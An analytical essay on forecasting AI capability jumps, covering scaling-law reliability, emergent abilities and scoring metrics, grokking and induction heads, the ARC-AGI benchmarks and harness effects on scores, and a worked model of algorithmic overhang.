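Language models face a much wider range of tasks than image classifiers, and their results are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tests from an earlier study of models of different sizes. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and could be predicted from the loss. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

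Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. A test of common sense showed an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Another test seemed to have no trend in one study because the models were too similar to reveal it. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement may make scaling more predictable. Their count also covers standard tests in general, not tests chosen because they differ greatly from the training data.

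Chemistry allows a more direct test of distribution shift because researchers can measure how much molecules differ. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) covers models with between 500,000 and 1 billion parameters that predict molecules written as text. On molecules that differed in weight from the training set, the smallest model's loss was 5.9 times its loss on ordinary test molecules, while the largest model's was 2.8 times. On the molecules most unlike the training set, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.3. But this gap narrowed with scale on only two of the four training collections and widened on the other two, which were smaller. When the models generated molecules freely, those molecules stayed close to the training data, and scaling did not improve this.

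In other cases, a lack of improvement with size came from how developers had trained the models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that among models that had only learned to predict text, larger ones did not clearly do better on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Larger models did do better after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

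More capable models can do worse than weaker ones out of distribution. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tests how well language models continue a series of numbers. When the series followed the course of an epidemic, with accelerating growth that might suddenly reverse, more capable models made worse forecasts (a correlation of −0.62 across 27 models). They made better forecasts when the series grew in a straight line (0.61 across 30 models). A plausible explanation is that stronger models recognize the accelerating pattern more reliably and continue it past the point where it ends.

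### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) got many people interested in sudden improvement. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

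One of their examples, Word in Context, bears directly on step 2. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the major change of architecture they had suggested. GPT-3's developers knew the model better than almost anyone, yet they mistook a difference of degree for a difference of kind. Failure at the largest size so far is weak evidence about the next size, though this example doesn't show that other skeptics are making the same mistake.

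*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the apparent jumps in ability come mostly from how researchers score answers. If a model has probability p of getting each token right, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, the chance of success is roughly p^L, so steady improvement in p can look like a sudden new ability.

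One example is a 30-step task in which every step has to be right. Errors are assumed to be independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't affect the next.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80 to 90 percent, the model makes half as many mistakes but still almost never finishes a 30-step task. Going from 90 to 99 percent raises its success rate from 4 to 74 percent. A small test makes this jump look even more sudden. A model with 80 percent accuracy per step would complete about one task in 800, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 200.

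Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit based on the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 percent of the claims involved one of two scoring methods. One gives no credit unless the answer matches exactly, and the other gives full credit if the option the model rates most likely is correct and none otherwise.

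This is a good reason to doubt that those models changed suddenly inside. But partial credit is no use to someone who needs all 30 steps done correctly, so usefulness can jump even if the underlying ability improves steadily. A modest gain in reliability at each step might move an AI from rarely finishing a job to usually finishing it. Real tasks also allow corrections. A system that catches and fixes half its mistakes raises its accuracy from 90 to 95 percent per step and completes five times as many 30-step tasks.

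Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but they doubted that it explained everything. Some later experiments support that doubt. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On eight, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, two exams and two sets of math word problems, models of every size stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared on the two exams when Du and colleagues scored models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, which is a continuous measure.

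After the threshold, though, scores climbed gradually, which is a change of rate rather than a jump in the terms used here. A forecaster who looked only at weaker models would have missed the change, but regular tests of each new model would have shown the climb beginning.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that random variation between training runs can also produce sudden changes. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes, some models succeeded, others failed, and few fell in between, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched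 abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of learning a skill at one size, 40 percent at the next and 80 percent at the third. If a laboratory trains one model at each size, the most likely sequence is two failures followed by a success, and the laboratory may conclude that models can learn the skill only at the third size. Developers rarely repeat a training run to check, because large models are so expensive. If several laboratories train models of similar size, some models may learn the skill a generation before others, which would make progress across the field look smoother than progress at any one laboratory.

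Some limits do seem to be sharp, and no choice of metric removes them. In the addition experiment, models with only one layer were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers.

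### Sudden changes during training

Models can also change suddenly during a single training run. The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the model had one layer and the clock had 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 is 7.

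The network soon got its training examples right but failed on new ones. For a long time nothing seemed to change, and then its error on new examples dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm the network had learned, which turns each number into a rotation around a circle. They could then measure how much of the algorithm was present at each point in training. The algorithm had been growing gradually during the plateau, while memorized answers interfered with its output. The sharp drop came as the network removed the memorized part.

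The hidden change was smooth, but the researchers could measure it only because they already understood the finished algorithm. Someone who saw only the flat test results would have had no warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that researchers typically find measures of hidden change by analyzing the trained network and then looking back at earlier stages.

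Ordinary language models provide a second example. Transformers contain attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to use. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Anna Petrov" and "Anna" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of "Petrov", even if the name never appeared in training. Induction heads depend on another head in an earlier layer, which records what came before each token.

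*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form in a short window of training, causing a visible bump in the overall loss that one-layer models don't show. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a simplified version in which a model stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, then suddenly reached 99.99 percent and began to handle new examples and new pairings of labels. A mechanism for generalizing to new cases can therefore appear abruptly without any change in the training method.

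Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such changes in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten seeds learned it. When the researchers inserted the later copy's attention patterns into the earlier one, the earlier copy immediately gained most of the ability.

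Baherwani and colleagues tracked attention inside the model throughout training on a simpler artificial task, and the attention patterns also sharpened abruptly. Grokking therefore doesn't show that every sudden ability has been developing unnoticed for a long time.

Researchers may still get a warning if they know which component has to form first. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random seeds. When the earlier helper head formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The helper head typically formed first by about 15 percent of the training run. This is a single-author preprint, and it covers a mechanism that people already understood, whereas researchers wouldn't know which component to watch for an unknown mechanism.

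A leap within a training run also differs from a leap between successive released models. If a model acquires thousands of abilities at different moments, its average performance can improve smoothly even though each ability arrives suddenly. For general AI to arrive in a sudden leap, a single mechanism would have to improve a very wide range of tasks at once. Induction heads are the closest of these examples, since they affect enough of the text to show up in the average loss. But they produced a bump in a loss curve that was already falling, and the models were still far from general AI.

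### Better generalization or wider coverage?

Skeptics can accept most of these results and still deny that models generalize better as they grow. Developers usually increase data along with size, so tasks that were unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to the next. For example, a driving system handles snow better after training in it, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a sandstorm.

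Some evidence supports this view. In Taori and colleagues' tests, only diverse data improved robustness to several natural shifts. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's training data determines how improvement on one kind of text carries over to another. Model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect on this relationship. Larger models can still have lower loss on both kinds of text, as Kaplan and colleagues found, but the relationship between the two losses seems to stay much the same.

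To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary model size while keeping the training data fixed, and test the models on tasks at several measured distances from the nearest training examples. Larger models will probably do better at every distance, so higher scores on the distant tasks aren't enough. Those scores would have to rise by more than expected from the gains on nearby tasks, which is also how effective robustness is measured.

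A second experiment would keep the model's size fixed and add data, after removing any examples that resemble the distant tasks. If scores on those tasks still rose, the model would have learned something more general from the new data. If they rose only when developers put similar examples back, the better explanation would be that the training data now covered those tasks. People should take the same tests, because the generalization gap is a comparison between models and people.

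The addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a small version of the first test. The training examples never went beyond 35 digits, yet larger models were more likely to succeed at 40 digits. Wider coverage can't explain this improvement, so size alone sometimes improves generalization. But 40 digits is only slightly longer than 35, and the researchers had made the task easier by adding position hints and having the models write their answers backwards. The chemistry results also come from fixed collections of molecules, and the gap shrank in two cases and grew in two others.

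If most of the progress comes from training data covering more cases, step 2 is true at least for jobs too new or rare to provide many examples, and a new idea could produce the biggest jump in those jobs. If generalization itself improves with model size, the possible jump gets smaller with each larger model. Outsiders can't easily test which explanation is right for the strongest systems, because leading developers rarely publish their training data.

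## What the ARC-AGI tests show about jumps and trends

Researchers can get around the secrecy of training data by writing new tasks and keeping them secret. Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, has added two more. People can solve the puzzles without special knowledge, and the official scores come from puzzles that the foundation does not publish. AI models did very badly on each test at first and much better later. The tests therefore show a gap closing unusually clearly, though the same scores can look like a jump or a steady climb.

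### Puzzles and games

ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original test of colored-grid puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

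ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as the first test but puzzles that require longer chains of reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in order or work out what a symbol stands for, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle. One aim was to reduce the number of puzzles that near-trivial methods can solve, which were a weakness of the first test (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). On both tests, the score is the share of puzzles solved, and ARC Prize also reports the cost per puzzle.

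ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls or the goal, and has to explore, work out how the game responds and what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Twenty-five of the games are public, and the other 110 are private and harder.

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI on how efficiently it finishes each level compared with a typical successful human player. If the human needs h actions and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100 percent. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a model finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the human and then gets stuck. It earns 25 percent on each of the three, so its score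 for the game is 25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the formula doesn't penalize long thinking between moves.

This scoring heavily penalizes extra actions. A model that finished every level of every game but took four times as many actions as a human would score only 6 percent. A low score can therefore mean that a model solves almost nothing, or that it solves many levels but takes far more actions than a human would.

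ARC Prize states that people can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the 100 percent isn't an average score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but an average below 100 percent is to be expected when many testers don't finish.

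### ARC-AGI-1 and the arrival of o3

Four years of larger language models barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives GPT-3 a score of 0 in 2020 and GPT-4o a score of 5 percent in 2024. Both were base models, which answer without extended reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 percent.

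Chollet wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that "further progress is about new ideas". He credited them to adaptation at test time, in which a system builds a new procedure for the puzzle in front of it instead of retrieving one it learned in training. OpenAI had not published o3's design, but Chollet guessed that the system searched through many possible lines of reasoning, written in ordinary language, while another model judged which were promising.

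The best support for his view came later, in March 2026, when *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles take a person half a minute. Developers had continued to improve these models, but they remained weak without reasoning at test time. For this kind of task, step 2 of the argument looks right about base models.

Step 4, the claim that the idea arrives complete, looks weaker. In 2022, researchers found that language models reason better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The technique was first used with existing models. OpenAI then developed it internally and released o1, which also scored much higher than GPT-4o, before announcing o3. Meanwhile, competition teams had found another form of adaptation, test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in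 each new puzzle.

The size of the jump depends on which systems o3 is compared with. The GPT models gained 5 points in four years, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, o3's gain of about 71 points equals 57 years of progress, far above the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses. But programs built specifically for ARC rose from about 20 percent in 2020 to 53.5 percent in 2024, or about eight points a year. At its cheaper setting, o3 scored about 22 points higher than these programs, which is about three years of progress at their rate. This comparison is rough because the results come from different private sets of puzzles. ARC Prize noted that a large combination of cheap competition programs could reach 81 percent, more than o3 scored at its cheaper setting.

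General-purpose models are the better comparison for a question about general AI, and the jump among them was large. But this version of o3 wasn't entirely general-purpose, because OpenAI had trained it on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training contributed. OpenAI later released a different version of o3.

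### What extra thinking costs

On ARC-AGI-1, o3 cost about $26 per puzzle at its cheaper setting and $4,560 at its expensive one, at prices that ARC Prize applied later. The expensive setting scored 12 points higher but cost more than 170 times as much. A person costs about $5 per puzzle.

Percentage points are a poor unit for such comparisons, because a model that already scores 95 percent can gain at most five more. Log-odds avoid this problem. They are the natural logarithm of the share solved divided by the share unsolved:

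log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a score of 50 percent is 0, 75 percent is about 1.1, 90 percent is 2.2 and 99 percent is 4.6. The scale is symmetric around 50 percent, so 10 percent is −2.2.

In these units, using 172 times more compute raised o3's score from 1.1 to 1.9. If the same relationship had continued, reaching 92.5 percent would have taken another 37-fold increase in compute and cost about $170,000 per puzzle. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had scored 92.5 percent at $2.33 per puzzle. At its lowest setting, Opus 4.8 scored 88 percent at $0.67 per puzzle, which slightly beat o3's best score from less than a year and a half earlier and cost nearly 7,000 times less.

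Longer thinking can't explain such a fall in cost. Developers must have improved the models, though cheaper computation and training on similar puzzles could account for part of the fall. A single model's scores rise with inference compute, but most of the progress since o3 came from newer models.

For a single model, the gains from extra thinking also shrink. These are the results for Opus 4.8:

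| Effort setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | Not completed | – |

On ARC-AGI-1, going from the high setting to max more than doubled the cost but raised the score by only half a point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening of scores as typical.

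### The climb on ARC-AGI-2

Test-time adaptation produced a leap on the first test but initially did almost nothing on the second, a harder test in the same format. *ARC-AGI-2* reports a best result of 3.0 percent as of May 2025, even though test-time adaptation already existed when the second test came out. If it had given machines a general ability to solve new puzzles, reasoning models should have done well on the second test from the start.

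Scores then rose through the middle of the range. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the best competition entry had scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle, and other systems had scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 and 54 percent at $30. Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent in June 2026. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4 percent for Opus 5.

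This looks like fast continuous progress. Someone who tested new systems every few months would have seen scores at most levels on the way up. Chollet could still be right that a new idea was necessary, because developers may have spent those fourteen months refining it. If so, the idea had to be developed for a long time before it brought high scores on harder puzzles, which counts against step 5.

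### ARC-AGI-3 in log-odds

The best score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on July 24. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's model on the standard version of the test. In percentage points, progress seems to have accelerated sharply, from about 7 a month before July 24 to about 24 a month afterwards.

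In log-odds, the three scores are −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5. The score rose 4.5 units in four months, then 1.4 units in about six weeks. Both gains are roughly one unit a month, so the apparent acceleration disappears. A score that rises by one unit a month goes from 5 percent to 27 percent in two months, to 73 percent in four and to 95 percent in six. A test score can therefore go from near zero to near 100 percent in half a year at a constant underlying pace.

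This trend is unreliable because it rests on three scores from three models, and the pattern no longer holds when two scores from the months between are added. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent in June, and Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released before Opus 5, scored 7.8 percent.

| Model | When in 2026 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | −5.3 |
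| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 1 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | +0.5 |

From March to June, the best score rose by about half a unit a month. From June 1 to July 24, it rose by nearly two units a month, then slowed to one. The rate may have changed in early summer, or the models may have come out at uneven intervals, but five points are too few to tell which.

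The scoring and testing conditions also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25 percent at launch. After ARC Prize revised the scoring in April, the published figure for the same model became 0.50 percent, a rise of 0.7 log-odds units. In June, ARC Prize changed the instructions to tell models explicitly that their notes would carry over to the next move. It didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. Opus 5 was tested only at high effort, while Astra's 62.7 percent came at maximum effort. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8 percent, which would lower the last rate to about 0.8 log-odds units a month. The score is also a squared measure of efficiency rather than a share of tasks solved, so log-odds are a convenient scale here but have no exact meaning.

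Recordings of the games show progress that the low scores largely hide. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on the private games and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent, but the way they played differed considerably. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these models often noticed what an action did without grasping the general rule, mistook a game for one they knew, or finished a level without learning from it. Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to get through the first level of one game and never stated its rule. Opus 4.8 worked out by the fifth frame that two objects moved as mirror images, and finished the level in 24 actions. In another game, however, Opus 4.8 completed three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth while switching between five contradictory theories.

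### The 99.9 percent score

A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it each frame of the game and keep a record of what has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest parts.

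OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep Sol's private reasoning and the other to summarize old material instead of deleting it (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. Without any change to the model, the score gained 1.4 log-odds units, as much as the best official score gained between July 24 and September.

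GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent and Opus 5's 30.2 percent don't show which model is better, because Opus 5 got its score on the harder private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported the result as a win for GPT-5.6 Sol. In an update to the article, Chollet said it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software designed for the test.

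ARC Prize then tested Astra in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarizing long records. The results on the 55 private games used for commercial models were very different:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Cost of run | Provider Adapter score | Cost of run |
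|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Unlike on the earlier tests, the highest effort setting was also the cheapest in both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks more before each move wastes fewer moves. Even so, the best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the 99.9 percent run about $340, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

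The most widespread headline compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out that the two figures come from different harnesses and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

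The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions in which the human testers played, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. The Standard harness is better for tracking progress over time, because earlier models were scored on the same setup. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it will report both scores from now on.

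The choice of harness also affects whether Astra looks like a jump. On the Standard harness, Astra continues a fast climb. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3 percent at maximum effort in July, and Astra scored 98.6 percent on harder games in September. The difference is at least 4.7 log-odds units, several times what we would expect from the Standard scores over the same period. But this setup has only one earlier score, which OpenAI measured itself, and one score can't establish a trend for a jump to stand out from. Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near 100 percent. Astra's scores of 98.6 and 99.9 percent are only 1.3 points apart but differ by 2.7 log-odds units.

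ARC Prize called Astra's results "a noticeable step-function change", and its president, Greg Kamradt, used similar words in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize's strongest evidence is that Astra, in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

This result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, models tended to fail until they worked out how a game functioned, and then to play about as efficiently as people. Within an unfamiliar game, Astra learned from less experience than the typical successful player, a counterexample to the claim that AI always needs more practice. But the measure leaves out everything Astra learned in training, while Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for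 earlier knowledge and experience.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. A model can generate new puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 or 2, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from the successful attempts. Repeating this a million times would cover so much of the test's range that few private puzzles would be truly unfamiliar. The team that won the 2025 competition used artificial puzzles and test-time training to reach 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

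*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models have probably had such practice, deliberately or not. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on a puzzle, it wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. These are the correct ARC colors, but the instructions gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model had evidently seen ARC material before, though this doesn't show how much practice it had or how much it helped.

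ARC Prize tried to make the third test harder to prepare for by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. Its designers also checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. The approach seems to work against specialized harnesses. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 on another game.

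A model trained on thousands of varied games might still do better on all of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and hasn't explained the gain. The article also reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

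One would expect this pattern if wider coverage explains part of the gain. But Ning can't see Anthropic's training data, and a result from one private collection could have other causes. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many games may teach a model to explore and plan in ways that carry over to only some unfamiliar games.

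### From near zero to near full marks

A rise in scores from near zero to near saturation refutes the claim that AI could never do those tasks. It can't refute step 2 on its own, because step 2 is about what the methods of the time could do with more scale, and the methods may have changed during the rise. ARC-AGI-1 is informative because it lets us compare base models with reasoning models. Base models remained weak while reasoning models succeeded, which suggests that the two designs differ in kind, at least for these puzzles.

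No such comparison exists for ARC-AGI-3. The models that scored below 1 percent in March were already reasoning models. If Anthropic and OpenAI improved them by extending the same methods, a gap that looked almost total was a difference of degree. If one of the companies found a new idea, the score may be a result of it. We can't tell from the companies' published results which of these happened.

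A near-zero starting score is also weak evidence of a difference in kind, because the designers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. A new version of the test will begin with low scores even if the overall gap has narrowed. Choosing tasks this way also makes the later rise in scores look steep, as it did with the photographs chosen because one image classifier had failed on them.

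A nearly full score also does not show that the gap has closed elsewhere. ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is general AI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove that a system is general AI. The games have fixed rules, clear endings and a small set of possible actions. A manager who takes over a failing project has none of these, and may not learn for months whether a decision was right.

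In 2024, Chollet proposed the broader criterion that general AI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Researchers could track progress towards this by measuring how much work it takes to find such tasks and how long they stay hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for about five years, until o3. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90 percent within sixteen months of its launch, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 did so in less than six months, if one accepts the Provider Adapter result. Three tests, the last of them in a new format, are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the generalization gap could close over a series of tests that each stay hard for less time than the one before, even if scores on some of them jump.

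## When a new algorithm produces a jump

Reasoning models' scores jumped on one set of ARC-AGI puzzles, then improved gradually on a harder set. Step 5 of the argument requires a similar jump across a much wider range of tasks. Whether a new method produces such a jump depends largely on how much compute developers already have when they find it.

### Two error curves

A model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of its training compute, so two numbers are enough to describe a method:

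error = a·C^(−b)

In the formula a·C^(−b), C is compute, a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. For example, using invented numbers and an invented unit of compute, an old method might follow 10·C^(−0.05) and a new one 20·C^(−0.10). The new method is worse at small scale because its a is twice as large, but it gains more from every increase in compute. The curves cross where C^0.05 = 2, so C is 2^20, or about a million units.

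If someone finds the new method just as the largest training runs reach a million units of compute, the error doesn't jump, because both methods give an error of 5 at that scale. Only the rate of improvement changes. If compute grows fivefold a year, the error falls by about 8 percent a year before the discovery and about 15 percent a year after it.

If the new method is found only when the largest runs use 10 billion units of compute, error at that scale drops from 3.16 to 2.0. The old method would need about 9,500 times as much compute to reach 2.0, which would take 5.7 years if compute grows fivefold a year. The discovery therefore brings 5.7 years of progress at once, and error then falls faster than before.

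| Compute at discovery | Old error | New error | Extra compute the old method needs to match | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | None | None |
| 10^8 | 3.98 | 3.17 | 95 times | 2.8 years |
| 10^10 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 9,500 times | 5.7 years |
| 10^13 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 9.5 million times | 10 years |

The compute beyond the crossing point is an overhang, and its effect follows a simple rule. If C₀ is the compute at which the curves cross, the old method needs (C/C₀)^(b_new/b_old − 1) times as much compute to match the new one. When compute grows at a steady rate, the jump in years is therefore

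(b_new/b_old − 1) × (years since the largest runs passed the crossing point)

In the example, the new exponent is twice the old one, so the jump is as long as the delay. If the new exponent were only 40 percent larger, an idea that came 5.7 years late would bring a jump of 2.3 years. The idea would have to come 25 years late for the jump to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

A method that lowers a but doesn't change b reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so discovering it later doesn't produce a larger jump. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold reduction is equivalent to 1.4 years of growth.

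The rule fails if the old method's error has a floor. For example, if the error could never fall below 2.5, no amount of compute would get it to 2.0. Step 2 is the claim that the generalization gap works this way, and this is the case most favorable to a jump. Even then, the first system built on the new method might only reach 2.4, a small improvement on the past trend.

### What makes the jump smaller

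The 5.7-year figure assumes that developers use the new method at full scale on their first attempt and get its best performance. Researchers usually try an idea on small models, and at 10,000 units the new method's error is 8.0, compared with 6.3 for the old one. If they persist, starting at a million units and using ten times more every four months, they roughly match the old record after eight months. They then set two new records, four months apart, each worth just under three years of progress.

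Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most important innovations in a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek work best at scale. It also claims that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop the largest advances. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper disputed this second claim, arguing that all three of the largest advances had started at tiny scale. The first claim and the commenter's objection can both be right, since a method that works best at scale can still begin in a small model.

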